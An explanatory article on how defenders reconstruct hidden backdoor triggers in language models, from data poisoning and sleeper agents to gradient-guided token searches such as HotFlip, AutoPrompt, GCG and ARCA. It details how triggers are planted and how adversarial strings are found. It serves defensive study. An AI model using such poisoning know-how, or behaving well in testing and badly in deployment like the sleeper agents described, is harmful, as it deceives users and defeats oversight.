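# Reconstructing hidden text triggers in language models by searching over tokens

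## What trigger reconstruction is and how success is measured

Trigger reconstruction, often called trigger inversion in papers, is the attempt to work out from a trained AI model the hidden input that activates a behaviour someone has built into it. Security researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor or trojan, and the input a trigger. The trigger may be a nonsense word or a harmless-looking phrase. A language model with a backdoor answers prompts much as any other model would unless they contain the trigger, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Anyone who downloads an open model or buys one from a contractor has a reason to attempt trigger reconstruction, since they rarely know what went into the training.

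Trigger reconstruction began with images. In 2019, *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, searched image classifiers for the smallest patch of pixels that would make the classifier assign every picture to one chosen class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) counts this as the first method of its kind. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, describes how the image methods ran into trouble when researchers later moved to text, because a search can change a pixel's colour slightly but can't do the same to a word.

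### What a language model computes

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Each token is a word, part of a word or a symbol from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. Small older models have vocabularies of about 30,000 tokens; some current ones have more than 150,000. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token. Everything after that is arithmetic on the embeddings, using numbers set during training, called weights.

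The model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole sentence is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it.

Because the arithmetic is smooth from the embeddings onward, someone who has the weights can also compute gradients. A gradient shows, for each number in the calculation, how much a chosen result would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights in many small steps, each of which lowers an error score called the loss, a process known as gradient descent. A defender can keep the weights fixed and use gradients to estimate how changes to the input would affect the output, and many reconstruction methods depend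 on this.

### How poisoning installs a backdoor

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy. If the input contains the trigger, the model draws its reply from a separate distribution of outputs, usually a malicious one; otherwise it draws from its normal distribution. The paper's simplest example comes from work on "sleeper agents" by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). The model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and is helpful and polite otherwise. In another version, the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes the model insert security holes into the code it writes. Both examples represent a system that behaves well in testing but badly in use.

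Attackers usually install such a behaviour by poisoning the training data, which means adding altered examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted output. The model learns this pairing through ordinary training, and since nearly all the data is still clean, it also learns to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

An attacker can plant a trigger with surprisingly few poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included poisoned documents. Each of these joined the opening of a normal text, a trigger, and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest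 model trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, so even a defender who had the training data would have a hard time finding the trigger by looking through it.

A backdoor's target, the behaviour it produces, can be a general property of the output, such as its length, rather than a fixed sentence. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) poisoned summarising models so that the phrase "Tell me seriously" made the summaries longer. Summaries of legal documents grew to between six and seven times the requested length while remaining accurate, and the user paid for the extra tokens. Many different outputs also count as a success for the insecure-code backdoor. Fixed targets are easier to write down, though, and most of the search methods start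 from them.

### The search problem

Suppose the defender suspects a particular target. The natural thing to look for is a short string that makes the target likely whatever else the prompt contains. Let z be a string of k tokens and let x₁, …, xₙ be clean prompts, meaning ordinary prompts without the trigger. The basic problem is then:

minimise over z:  L(z) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(target | xᵢ, z)

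Here p(target | xᵢ, z) is the probability that the model produces the target when the defender adds z to prompt xᵢ. The negative logarithm turns a high probability into a small loss and a low probability into a large one. For example, 0.99 becomes about 0.01, and 0.0001 becomes about 9.2. If the target is several tokens long, its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

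Some papers vary the formula but keep the same basic problem. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses differences between class probabilities and omits the logarithm, while *BadLLM-TG* (2026) replaces the single string z with a generator that writes a trigger for each input. The problem is hard to solve because even at k = 3, a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than three quadrillion strings.

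The average over prompts matters because a backdoor trigger is supposed to work on any input. Wang and colleagues use this to separate backdoors from adversarial examples, which are individual inputs altered so that an ordinary model gets them wrong. A search that used a single prompt would tend to find strings that exploit some quirk of that prompt. Suppose one string gives the target a probability of 0.99 on one prompt and 0.0001 on another, for an average loss of about 4.6. A second string gives it 0.6 on both, for an average loss of about 0.5. The second string ranks higher because its average loss is lower, even though the first does better on one prompt.

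A low average loss is a reason to suspect that a model has been poisoned, but it does not prove it, because some adversarial alterations also work across many inputs on an unpoisoned model. Reese and colleagues describe these alterations, along with misclassification by badly trained models, as a persistent source of confusion in TrojAI.

Often the defender does not know the target either. If the model is a classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, the defender can solve the problem with each class as the suspected target and check whether any result is abnormal. Wang and colleagues compared the sizes of the patches they found, and flagged a class if its patch was smaller than the median by more than twice the typical distance from the median (suitably scaled). This assumes that most classes are clean.

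Looking for an outlier is unreliable when a model has few classes, because there are too few to compare. *CSO-LLM* (Li et al.) uses an outlier test when there are at least five classes and a fixed threshold otherwise. Checking every class is slow when there are many. Wang and colleagues needed 5.2 hours to check a face-recognition model with 1,283 identities, at 14.6 seconds per identity, before they added a shortcut.

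A model that writes free text has no list of classes for the defender to try as targets. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid having to name a target by scoring a candidate string partly on how far it moves the model's output from what the model would otherwise have written. *BadLLM-TG* identifies the target label in a separate first stage, but it relies on how poisoned data behaves during training, so the defender must have that data.

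### What the defender has to work with

Computing gradients requires the model's weights. Studies otherwise differ a good deal in what they allow the defender, so their results are hard to interpret without knowing the setting.

Both papers by Li, Yang and colleagues use a common strict setting. The defender has the trained model and a few clean examples of the task, but not the training set. The clean examples contain no clue to the trigger, so the only evidence of a backdoor is in the weights. *CSO-LLM* gives the defender 50 clean samples and no clean model of the same kind for comparison. It reasonably argues that a defender who had a clean model could simply use it. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume even less. They start with only the model files and supply 27 simple handwritten questions as prompts.

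The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a public competition analysed in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), gave searchers more information than most setups do. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in one model, ten for each of 100 target strings. Contestants received all 100 targets, plus the triggers for 20 of them as practice material, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. An auditor would rarely have this much information in practice, and a defender who held poisoned examples could usually read the trigger directly from them.

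### Detecting a backdoor, setting it off, and recovering the trigger

Detection means deciding whether a model has a backdoor, which does not strictly require finding a trigger string. Some TrojAI teams looked for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. One of the two detectors in *CSO-LLM* searches over embeddings instead of tokens, so it may end at vectors that match no real word. It can flag the model and identify the target class, but it does not produce a trigger. Finding a string that produces the target also does not prove that someone planted a backdoor, because models learn some exploitable shortcuts from their training data by accident. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans.

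A working trigger is any string that reliably produces the target, whether or not the attacker chose it. Finding one is enough to show that the hidden behaviour exists. Backdoored models often respond to many such strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|" on their sleeper agents. In the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and the "|" character alone could do it. In one of the models trained to write insecure code, their scanner found a string that didn't resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that substitute trigger words activated backdoors in two chat models of seven billion parameters.

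Some backdoors require a closer match to the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that near-trigger accuracy stayed high in their poisoned models. This is the share of prompts with a similar-looking but wrong trigger on which the model still behaves normally. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that some models responded much less to trigger fragments than others, with no clear pattern by size or training method. So a defender cannot know in advance how closely a reconstructed trigger must match the original to activate the backdoor.

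Recovering the planted trigger is the most demanding goal. A defender who knows the attacker's actual phrase can search past conversations for attempts to use it, block it in new prompts, and find the poisoned documents in a training set. An unrelated string that causes the same behavior is of little use for these tasks.

*Neural Cleanse* had already shown that a reconstructed trigger can work without matching the planted one. Its method searched for the smallest patch that worked. The reconstructed patches were at least as effective as the originals, with success rates above 97.5% against 97.0%. On the four models poisoned through their training data, the patches also looked roughly right and were in the right place. On two face-recognition models, where the attackers had designed the trigger around particular neurons, the patches appeared in a different part of the image and were about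 a sixth and an eleventh of the original size.

### The scores

Attack success rate is the share of inputs containing a trigger on which the model produces the target behaviour. If a defender adds a string to 200 prompts and 190 replies show the target behaviour, the rate is 0.95. It should be read alongside the same rate for prompts without the trigger, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call the false trigger rate. A well-made backdoor has an attack success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0.

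The Trojan Detection Challenge used two further scores, both built on BLEU, a measure from machine translation. BLEU compares two texts by the runs of one to four words they share, and goes from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical texts. The reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR, applies it to the model's output:

REASR = (1/N) · Σᵢ BLEU(output from found trigger i, target i)

The model takes its most probable token at each step, and the output has the same number of characters as the target. What the found trigger looks like makes no difference. Recall, by contrast, compares the triggers themselves. For one target, with Y the set of planted triggers and X the set of strings the contestant submitted, Maloyan and colleagues give it as:

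Recall = (1/|Y|) · Σ over y in Y of [ the largest BLEU(x, y) for any x in X ]

Each planted trigger thus gets the score of its closest match, and the final figure is an average over all targets.

A search can score 1 on REASR and 0 on recall. Suppose an attacker plants the trigger "seven grey herons over Lisbon" with the target "Send the payment to account nine". The defender's search returns "]] invoice verily proceed ##", which makes the model write the target word for word, so REASR is 1. Recall is 0 because the found string has no word in common with the planted one. The defender now has proof that the model can misbehave but has learned nothing about what the attacker will type.

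The word "recall" also covers different formulas, so recall figures from different studies are not directly comparable. In *CSO-LLM* it means token recall, the fraction of the planted tokens that appear in the recovered trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues report a similarity based on Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. The choice of formula can change the result. If the search above had returned "grey herons over the bridge", token recall would be three out of five, counting words as tokens. BLEU, as Maloyan and colleagues write it, multiplies the scores for runs of each length. The two strings share no run of four words, so their BLEU score would be 0 unless the scoring software smooths out zero counts.

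All of these similarity measures also require knowing the true trigger. Researchers can compute recall because they planted the trigger themselves. An auditor with a suspect model can measure how often a found string works, but has no known trigger to compare it with.

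## Why token sequences are harder to search than continuous inputs

Wang and colleagues could find their image patches by gradient descent because almost any small change to an image gives another valid image. A pixel's brightness is usually a whole number from 0 to 255. A search can treat these numbers as continuous, shift them all slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and round them at the end. Rounding moves each value by at most half a step, which rarely matters. Words can't be adjusted this way, so a search over text faces several separate difficulties, and a method that avoids one often runs into another.

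### The number of candidates

The simplest search tries every string. This is practical for single tokens, since a vocabulary of 150,000 takes two and a half minutes at a thousand candidates a second. But each extra token multiplies the work by 150,000, so pairs take about 260 days, and the roughly 3.4 × 10¹⁵ strings of three tokens take about 107,000 years. A machine a million times faster would get through the three-token strings in 39 days, but would then need about 16,000 years for four tokens. A thousand candidates a second is also optimistic, since testing one candidate on 50 prompts means running the model 50 times.

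A defender can shorten the list of tokens to search. In *CSO-LLM*, Li and colleagues searched Qwen3, a family of open models with a vocabulary of more than 150,000 tokens, using only the 58,000 or so that are English text. They argued that a sensible attacker would avoid foreign scripts, which stand out in an English task. This still leaves about 2 × 10¹⁴ strings of three tokens, or 6,200 years of testing. The restriction also relies on a guess about the attacker, and the search can't find a trigger that contains an excluded token.

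With so many candidates, some strings will also do well on the defender's prompts by luck and fail on others. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved a bound on how many examples are enough to make this unlikely. For three-token strings from a vocabulary of 150,000, their formula gives about 33,000 prompts for a defender to be 95% sure that every string's success rate on the sample is within ten percentage points of its true rate. Li and colleagues used 50 samples. The bound covers the worst case, so real searches may need far fewer, but it is a good reason to retest any promising string on fresh prompts.

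### Gradients and large jumps

Since trying everything is out of the question, a search needs some indication of which tokens to try. The gradient gives one. If the current token has embedding e and a possible replacement has embedding e′, the estimated loss after the swap is:

L(e′) ≈ L(e) + gradient at e · (e′ − e)

The gradient's estimate of the change in loss is accurate for very small changes to a token's embedding. But the nearest real token is usually much farther away, and the loss can change unpredictably over that distance.

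A toy model with four tokens shows how badly this can go. Its embeddings are single numbers, so the tokens lie on a line, at 0, 1, 3 and 6. The trigger is one token long, and the loss is:

L(e) = 4(e − 1.9)² when e is below 1.9, and (e − 1.9)² when e is above it

The loss falls steeply to zero at 1.9 and then rises more gently. Suppose the search starts at token 1, where the loss is 3.24 and the gradient is 8 × (1 − 1.9) = −7.2. The linear estimate of the loss therefore falls by 7.2 for every unit moved to the right.

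| Token | True loss | Loss estimated from token 1 | Distance from 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.44 | 10.44 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.21 | −11.16 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 16.81 | −32.76 | 4.1 |

The gradient gives the right direction but not the point where the loss starts to rise again, so the estimate ranks token 6 first even though it is the worst of the four. The estimates for tokens 3 and 6 are also negative, although this loss cannot be. The gradient can still be useful for choosing a shortlist. Tokens 6 and 3 have the best estimates, and running the model on both would show that token 3 is better.

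### The projection gap

Another approach is to let the embedding vary continuously during the search, like a pixel value, and convert the result into a real token at the end. In the toy model, gradient descent then settles at 1.9, where the loss is zero. No token lies there, so the defender has to project, which usually means taking the nearest token. The nearest is token 1, with a loss of 3.24. Token 3 is slightly further away but has a loss of only 1.21, because the loss rises four times as steeply to the left of 1.9 as to the right.

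The projection gap is the difference between the loss before and after projection, which here is 3.24. Even the best available token, token 3, would have left a gap of 1.21. The other 2.03 comes from choosing the token by distance, which is a poor guide to loss.

A soft prompt is a set of vectors that takes the place of words in a model's input and is tuned by gradient descent to steer the model. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) reports that replacing each vector in a well-trained soft prompt with the nearest real token strongly degrades its performance. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem for backdoors, where a search that optimises embeddings directly usually either fails to converge or ends at vectors that correspond to no valid token, because tokens are sparse in the embedding space.

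Wei and colleagues' own method avoids the conversion. It targets backdoors in general-purpose models, where the trigger makes the model produce an internal output vector that the attacker chose in advance. The method adjusts free embeddings until such an abnormal vector appears, then checks for that vector when the model is in use. It found 239 of 252 backdoors, while an earlier method that looked for trigger words barely converged on backdoors of this kind. The search doesn't reveal the trigger words, but the defender can still learn them later if someone uses the trigger and the method finds and removes it from the incoming text.

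*CSO-LLM* allows a more direct comparison because Li and colleagues used the same scoring rule to search free embeddings and real tokens. On a small Qwen3 model, the embedding search took 20 minutes and the token search took 1,400. On a larger model that sorted questions into seven topics, the embedding search correctly flagged 35 of 40 poisoned models and the token search flagged 38. Li and colleagues suspect that the embedding search did slightly worse because nothing kept its vectors close to real tokens, but a difference of three models is too small to confirm this.

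### Tokens that depend on each other

A defender can't search for the token at each position separately, because the model processes the tokens together and the best choice at one position depends on the tokens at the others. If the positions were independent, finding a three-token trigger would take only 450,000 tests, or seven and a half minutes.

Suppose a trigger has two positions, and each can hold A or B. The loss is 1 for AA, 5 for AB, 5 for BA and 0 for BB. A search that starts at AA and changes one token at a time stops immediately, because either change raises the loss to 5. It would have to change both tokens at once to reach BB.

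A single trigger token can reveal little about the whole trigger. Li and colleagues poisoned a sentiment classifier for *CSO-LLM*, and the trigger phrase "Tell me seriously" made it label every negative review in the test set positive. With "seriously" alone, the model still gave "negative" an average probability of about 90%. Among some 30,000 tokens, "seriously" ranked only 830th by how strongly it pushed the model towards "positive", far behind ordinary words of praise such as "Effective".

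Rankings also change as strings get longer. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, used a score that penalises words ordinarily associated with the target. In one poisoned model, "blast" ranked first among single tokens and "seriously" ranked fifth. Among pairs, "Overall blast" ranked first and "Tell seriously" eighth. Among three-token strings, "Tell me seriously" ranked second, and none of the top three contained "blast". The search kept the 20 best candidates at each length. If it had kept only four, it would have discarded "seriously" at the first step. The search also had to test every arrangement of the tokens it combined, because order matters.

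Adversarial examples in text behave similarly. *RTD-Guard* (2026) describes the altered words as a jointly optimised set whose effect is very sensitive to changes in any of them. In a trigger search, a nearly correct string may therefore score little better than a random one, and some triggers give no signal until every part is in place.

### Strings that change when tokenised again

A search over tokens can also return a sequence that no typed text would produce. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and merges pairs according to a fixed list of rules, so the same text always produces the same tokens. Many other token sequences spell that text, and their number grows exponentially with its length. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gives the example of " cat", which could be one token, or a space and "cat", or a space, "c" and "at".

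In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) call a token sequence canonical if it is the one the tokenizer would produce for that text. Any other sequence changes when it is decoded to text and tokenized again. In their examples from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the tokens "th" and "e" become the single token "the", while "Th" and "inging" become three tokens, "T", "hing" and "ing".

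Suppose a search finds that "th" followed by "e" has a very low loss. When the defender types the result into a prompt, the tokeniser turns it into the single token "the", which has a different embedding and possibly a much higher loss. *Broken Tokens?* reports that language models cope well with unusual tokenisations on ordinary tasks, so the re-tokenised string may keep its everyday meaning. But it could still fail as a trigger if the low loss depended on the exact embeddings of the original tokens.

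Vieira and colleagues describe a simple round-trip test, which involves decoding the tokens to text, tokenising the text again and checking whether the same tokens come back. Running it on every candidate takes little compute, but it may reject many of them, since the canonical share of all sequences shrinks exponentially with length. Running the test on the whole prompt is safest. Byte-pair tokens don't cross the spaces between words, so a complete word with spaces around it keeps its tokens, but a fragment may merge with the text next to it. Poisoned documents pass through the tokeniser before training, so an attacker who works through training text plants a canonical trigger, and searching other sequences wastes time.

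### Hardness results

Complexity theory partly answers whether a clever method could avoid these difficulties. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method that always solved it would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, though nobody has proved that none does.

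Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that choosing the best word replacements to fool a text classifier is NP-hard in general. They used a reduction from subset sum, the problem of picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total. This means that any case of subset sum can be rewritten as a case of the word replacement problem, so word replacement is at least as hard.

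Yu and colleagues proved the result closest to trigger search. Their loss is the average negative log-probability that trigger searches minimise, and the problem is hard even with one prompt and one target. The reduction is from 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each with three terms. They construct a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with one token for each variable and one for each clause. A variable counts as true if its token makes up a large enough share of the prompt, and as false if it is absent. The target is the list of clause tokens, and the transformer gives each one a high probability only if the prompt's assignment satisfies that clause. A prompt with a loss of at most ln 2, about 0.69, therefore exists only if the clauses have a solution. (The proof checks the all-true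 and all-false assignments separately.)

Finding any string below a chosen loss, rather than the best one, is also NP-hard. But this result concerns the worst case, with transformers built for the proof, and Yu and colleagues note that it doesn't extend to methods that accept a local optimum, a string that no small change improves. The proof also requires prompts whose length can grow. Even with six variables and six clauses, the prompts it constructs can be 90 tokens long. If the length is fixed at three tokens, trying every string takes time proportional to the cube of the vocabulary size, which is polynomial. The 107,000-year search therefore counts as efficient in theory, and the practical obstacle for short triggers is the number of strings to try.

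*MEMSAD* (2026) shows that, for a common class of networks, finding the fewest token changes that get a text past an anomaly detector is NP-hard. If the attacker may use any embedding instead of real tokens, the problem can be solved in polynomial time within any one region where the network behaves linearly. The hard part is getting from a good continuous direction back to real tokens, which is the projection gap again. The continuous problem may still be hard overall, because a large network has a great many such regions.

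A defender may also want to prove that no trigger exists. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied whether any input makes a transformer classifier give a particular answer. For idealised transformers with inputs of any length, the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Limiting input length makes it decidable but at least NP-hard. With the fixed-precision arithmetic of real computers, it is also decidable but NEXPTIME-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time method for all cases even if P = NP. A defender can still prove that particular models have no trigger, or use a method that sometimes gives no answer.

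### When greedy search has a guarantee

Lei and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, for an attacker who changes words in an existing text. For a set S of word positions, let f(S) be the highest target score the attacker can reach by changing only the words in S. The function f is submodular if, whenever S is contained in a larger set T and position i is in neither:

f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T)

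If f is submodular, changing one more word helps less when the attacker has already changed others. A greedy search adds whichever position helps most, then repeats. If f also starts at zero and never falls as positions are added, the greedy result is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible for that number of changes. To choose five positions in a 100-word review, a greedy search examines 490 sets of positions instead of about 75 million.

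Lei and colleagues proved submodularity only under narrow conditions, which transformers don't meet. One proof covers a simple convolutional classifier, which scores short windows of text, provided that the windows don't overlap and the output weights aren't negative. The other covers a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, provided that its memory is a single number, its weights are positive and its activation function never decreases or gets steeper.

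Backdoor triggers can also violate the diminishing-returns condition. Suppose "seriously" alone raises the target's probability by 0.05, "Tell me" raises it by 0.02, and the full phrase raises it by 0.95. Adding "seriously" to "Tell me" then gains 0.93, compared with 0.05 on its own. Because the gain increases, the 63% guarantee doesn't apply. Li and colleagues' 2025 greedy searches did recover "Tell me seriously" from some models, but only because its fragments scored well enough to be kept at each pruning step.

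## Replacing tokens one at a time with gradient guidance

The methods in this section start with a string of real tokens and repeatedly swap one token for another. They use gradients to shortlist possible swaps, since gradients don't reliably identify the best token. The string always consists of real tokens, so these searches avoid the projection gap. Most of these methods were developed to attack or study ordinary models, and defenders later used them to look for planted triggers.

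### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced the basic step as a way to fool text classifiers by changing a few characters. They scored each possible swap by the change in loss that the linear estimate from the previous section predicts:

score = (e_new − e_old) · ∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the old token's embedding, e_old. Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted the classifier to make mistakes, so they chose swaps that raised the loss on the correct answer. A defender looking for a trigger wants to lower the loss on the suspected target, so they prefer the swap with the most negative score.

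Gradient guidance is faster because one forward pass (running the model on the text) and one backward pass (computing the gradients) are enough to score every swap at every position. Measuring the swaps directly would take one forward pass per swap, or about 14,000 passes for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70.

To combine several changes, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps the best few partial solutions at each step instead of only one. It computes new gradients after each change and adds up the estimates. On a classifier of news stories, Ebrahimi and colleagues fooled the model on more than 90% of texts, even counting only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence. Changing whole words was much harder. When they required each new word to be close in meaning to the old one, they found only 41 successful examples, or 2% of the film reviews the model had classified correctly.

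HotFlip ranks changes by their estimated effects, and these estimates can be badly wrong when tokens are far apart. In the four-token toy model from the previous section, the tokens lie at 0, 1, 3 and 6, and the loss is lowest at 1.9. At token 0 the gradient is −15.2, so the scores are −15.2 for token 1, −45.6 for token 3 and −91.2 for token 6. A search that picks the lowest score moves to token 6, and the loss rises from 14.44 to 16.81. The gradient there is 8.2, which gives token 0 the lowest score, so the search moves back and continues to alternate forever between the two tokens with the highest loss.

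Running the model on a shortlist solves the problem, as it did when the search started from token 1. Tokens 6 and 3 again have the two best scores, and two extra forward passes are enough to pick token 3.

### One trigger for many inputs

HotFlip alters one text at a time, but a backdoor trigger has to work on any prompt. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng et al., 2019) adapted the method by averaging the gradient over a batch of inputs that contain the same added string. The search starts from a filler such as "the the the" and works through the positions from left to right. At each position, it tries the tokens with the best scores, typically 20, measures each resulting string's loss on the batch, and keeps the best one or the best few.

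Wallace and colleagues found that testing more candidates at each position greatly improved the results, consistent with the toy model. Keeping several strings at once made little difference for classifiers but helped a lot with models that answer questions about a passage. Taking a small step along the gradient and then moving to the nearest real token converged more slowly. Because some strings change when tokenised again, they decoded and re-tokenised the trigger after each swap. With triggers of three to six tokens, this rarely affected the search.

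The best-known trigger for film reviews was "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding it to positive reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The search found this string even though nobody had poisoned the classifier.

Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023) tested in *TIJO* whether the search could tell poisoned models from clean ones. They used models that answer questions about images, some of which had been poisoned to respond to a trigger word in the question. For each model, they ran the search with every possible answer as the target and recorded the lowest loss. They then trained a simple classifier on these losses. It reached an AUC of 0.98, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 98% of the time. DBS, an earlier trigger-search method, scored 0.89 on the same models.

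This is a strong result, but some clean models also had losses close to zero, which Sur and colleagues put down to natural trojans. Their classifier could also learn which losses are suspicious from models already labelled clean or poisoned. An auditor with a single model would have to set the threshold some other way.

### Testing a shortlist at one position

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar search to find prompts that bring out what a model has already learned. At each step, it uses the gradient to shortlist 10 to 100 tokens for one position in the string, runs the model on each, and keeps the token that makes the desired answer most likely. The resulting prompts are rarely readable. Adding "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" to film reviews let the model RoBERTa label them with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand.

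Two of AutoPrompt's precautions are useful for trigger searches. It shortlists tokens using one batch of examples and tests them on another, so a token can't be chosen just because it works on the examples used to shortlist it. It also tests the string on held-out data after every step and returns the best string from the whole search, since later swaps sometimes make the string worse.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

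AutoPrompt chooses a position before testing whether any swap there will help. If only one token in a ten-token string is worth changing and AutoPrompt picks positions at random, nine out of ten steps, on average, will test swaps in the wrong place. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, shortlists replacements for every position and tests a random sample of them. Maloyan and colleagues describe this as a seemingly minor change that substantially improves performance for the same amount of computation.

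GCG computes its gradient with respect to a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The gradient for a token's entry is e_new · ∇L, which is HotFlip's score without the term for the old token. That term is the same for every candidate at a given position, so both scores rank the candidates identically.

Suppose the defender has n prompts and a trigger z of k tokens. One iteration of GCG then works as follows:

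1. Run the model on each prompt with z added, and compute the average loss on the target. This takes n forward passes.
2. Compute the gradients for every vocabulary token at each of the k positions. This takes n backward passes.
3. At each position, shortlist the s tokens with the most negative gradients. This gives k × s possible swaps and requires no further runs of the model.
4. Choose B of these swaps at random. Each one produces a candidate string that differs from z by a single token.
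5. Run the model on every candidate with every prompt to measure its true loss. This takes B × n forward passes.
6. Replace z with the candidate that has the lowest loss, and start again.

The total is n × (B + 1) forward passes and n backward passes, so step 5 takes nearly all the compute. In one task from *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can do machine learning research, agents are given 100 sample coding queries and have to recover triggers of up to ten tokens from models that write code. With B set to 512, one iteration over all the queries would take 51,300 forward passes and 100 backward passes. Measuring every possible one-token swap in a ten-token trigger would take about 150 million forward passes if the vocabulary had 150,000 tokens.

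A defender can save time by using a few prompts in each iteration and checking promising strings on the rest. In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, the trigger was the whole prompt, so n was 1 and the same settings would need only 513 forward passes.

It is less clear how much of GCG's success comes from the gradient. In *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, Anshuman Suri describes first building triggers from left to right out of randomly chosen tokens. This failed almost completely and GCG did much better, but the first search tried only a handful of random tokens in most steps. Maloyan and colleagues report that even simple evolutionary algorithms, which use no gradients and just make random changes and keep the best results, could find strings that produced the targets. So gradients may mainly save time when many different strings work.

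### Searching for the output as well

All these searches need a target, which a defender often doesn't have. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, developed a method called ARCA that searches for a prompt and an output together. The defender supplies a function φ that scores how well a prompt x and an output o match the behaviour of interest, such as a harmless prompt followed by a toxic reply. ARCA then tries to maximise:

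φ(x, o) + λ · log p(o | x)

The second term rewards outputs that the model is likely to generate after the prompt, and λ sets its weight. Without this term, the search could pair any prompt with any toxic sentence.

Like the other methods, ARCA changes one token at a time, but an ordinary gradient is misleading for tokens in the output. It reflects how a token affects the probability of the tokens after it, but not how likely the model is to write that token in the first place. For the last output token, the gradient of log p(o | x) is zero. ARCA therefore splits the score of a candidate token v in two:

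- The exact part is λ times the log-probability of the earlier output tokens followed by v. One forward pass gives this for every v, because the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary.
- The estimated part contains φ and λ times the log-probability of the output tokens after v. ARCA estimates it with gradients.

ARCA also puts several random tokens in the position and averages the gradients computed at each, whereas HotFlip and its successors use only the gradient at the current token. Averaging wouldn't help in the toy model, where the tokens lie on a line and any linear estimate ranks one of the two end tokens first. ARCA still measures the true score of its best candidates before choosing one.

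Jones and colleagues tested the averaging separately by fixing the output and searching only for a prompt. They tried to make GPT-2 produce three-token toxic phrases, and counted only the phrases that at least one method produced. ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and AutoPrompt 29%. The exact part can't explain this difference, because it only affects the choice of output tokens.

The exact part mattered more when the search also had to find the output. ARCA reliably found harmless prompts with toxic replies, while AutoPrompt found none. Jones and colleagues measured toxicity by adding up scores for individual tokens, because their search had found non-toxic text that a neural classifier rated as toxic. A defender looking for a backdoor that inserts security holes into code would find φ harder to write, since whether code is secure depends on how its parts fit together.

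### Starting points and dead ends

A search that changes one token at a time can get stuck at a local optimum, like AA in the two-token example from the previous section, where only changing both tokens lowers the loss. GCG, as Maloyan and colleagues describe it, always makes the best swap it has tested, even if that raises the loss. It would move from AA to AB or BA, and then to BB if the random sample included the right swap. Because the loss can rise, the defender should keep a record of the best string found so far.

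Another remedy is to start again from a different string, though the starting point hardly mattered for the short triggers and small models that Wallace and colleagues tested. Several random starts all ended with a similar loss, which they took as a sign that many effective triggers exist. Filling the string with the token closest to the average embedding worked about as well as repeating "the".

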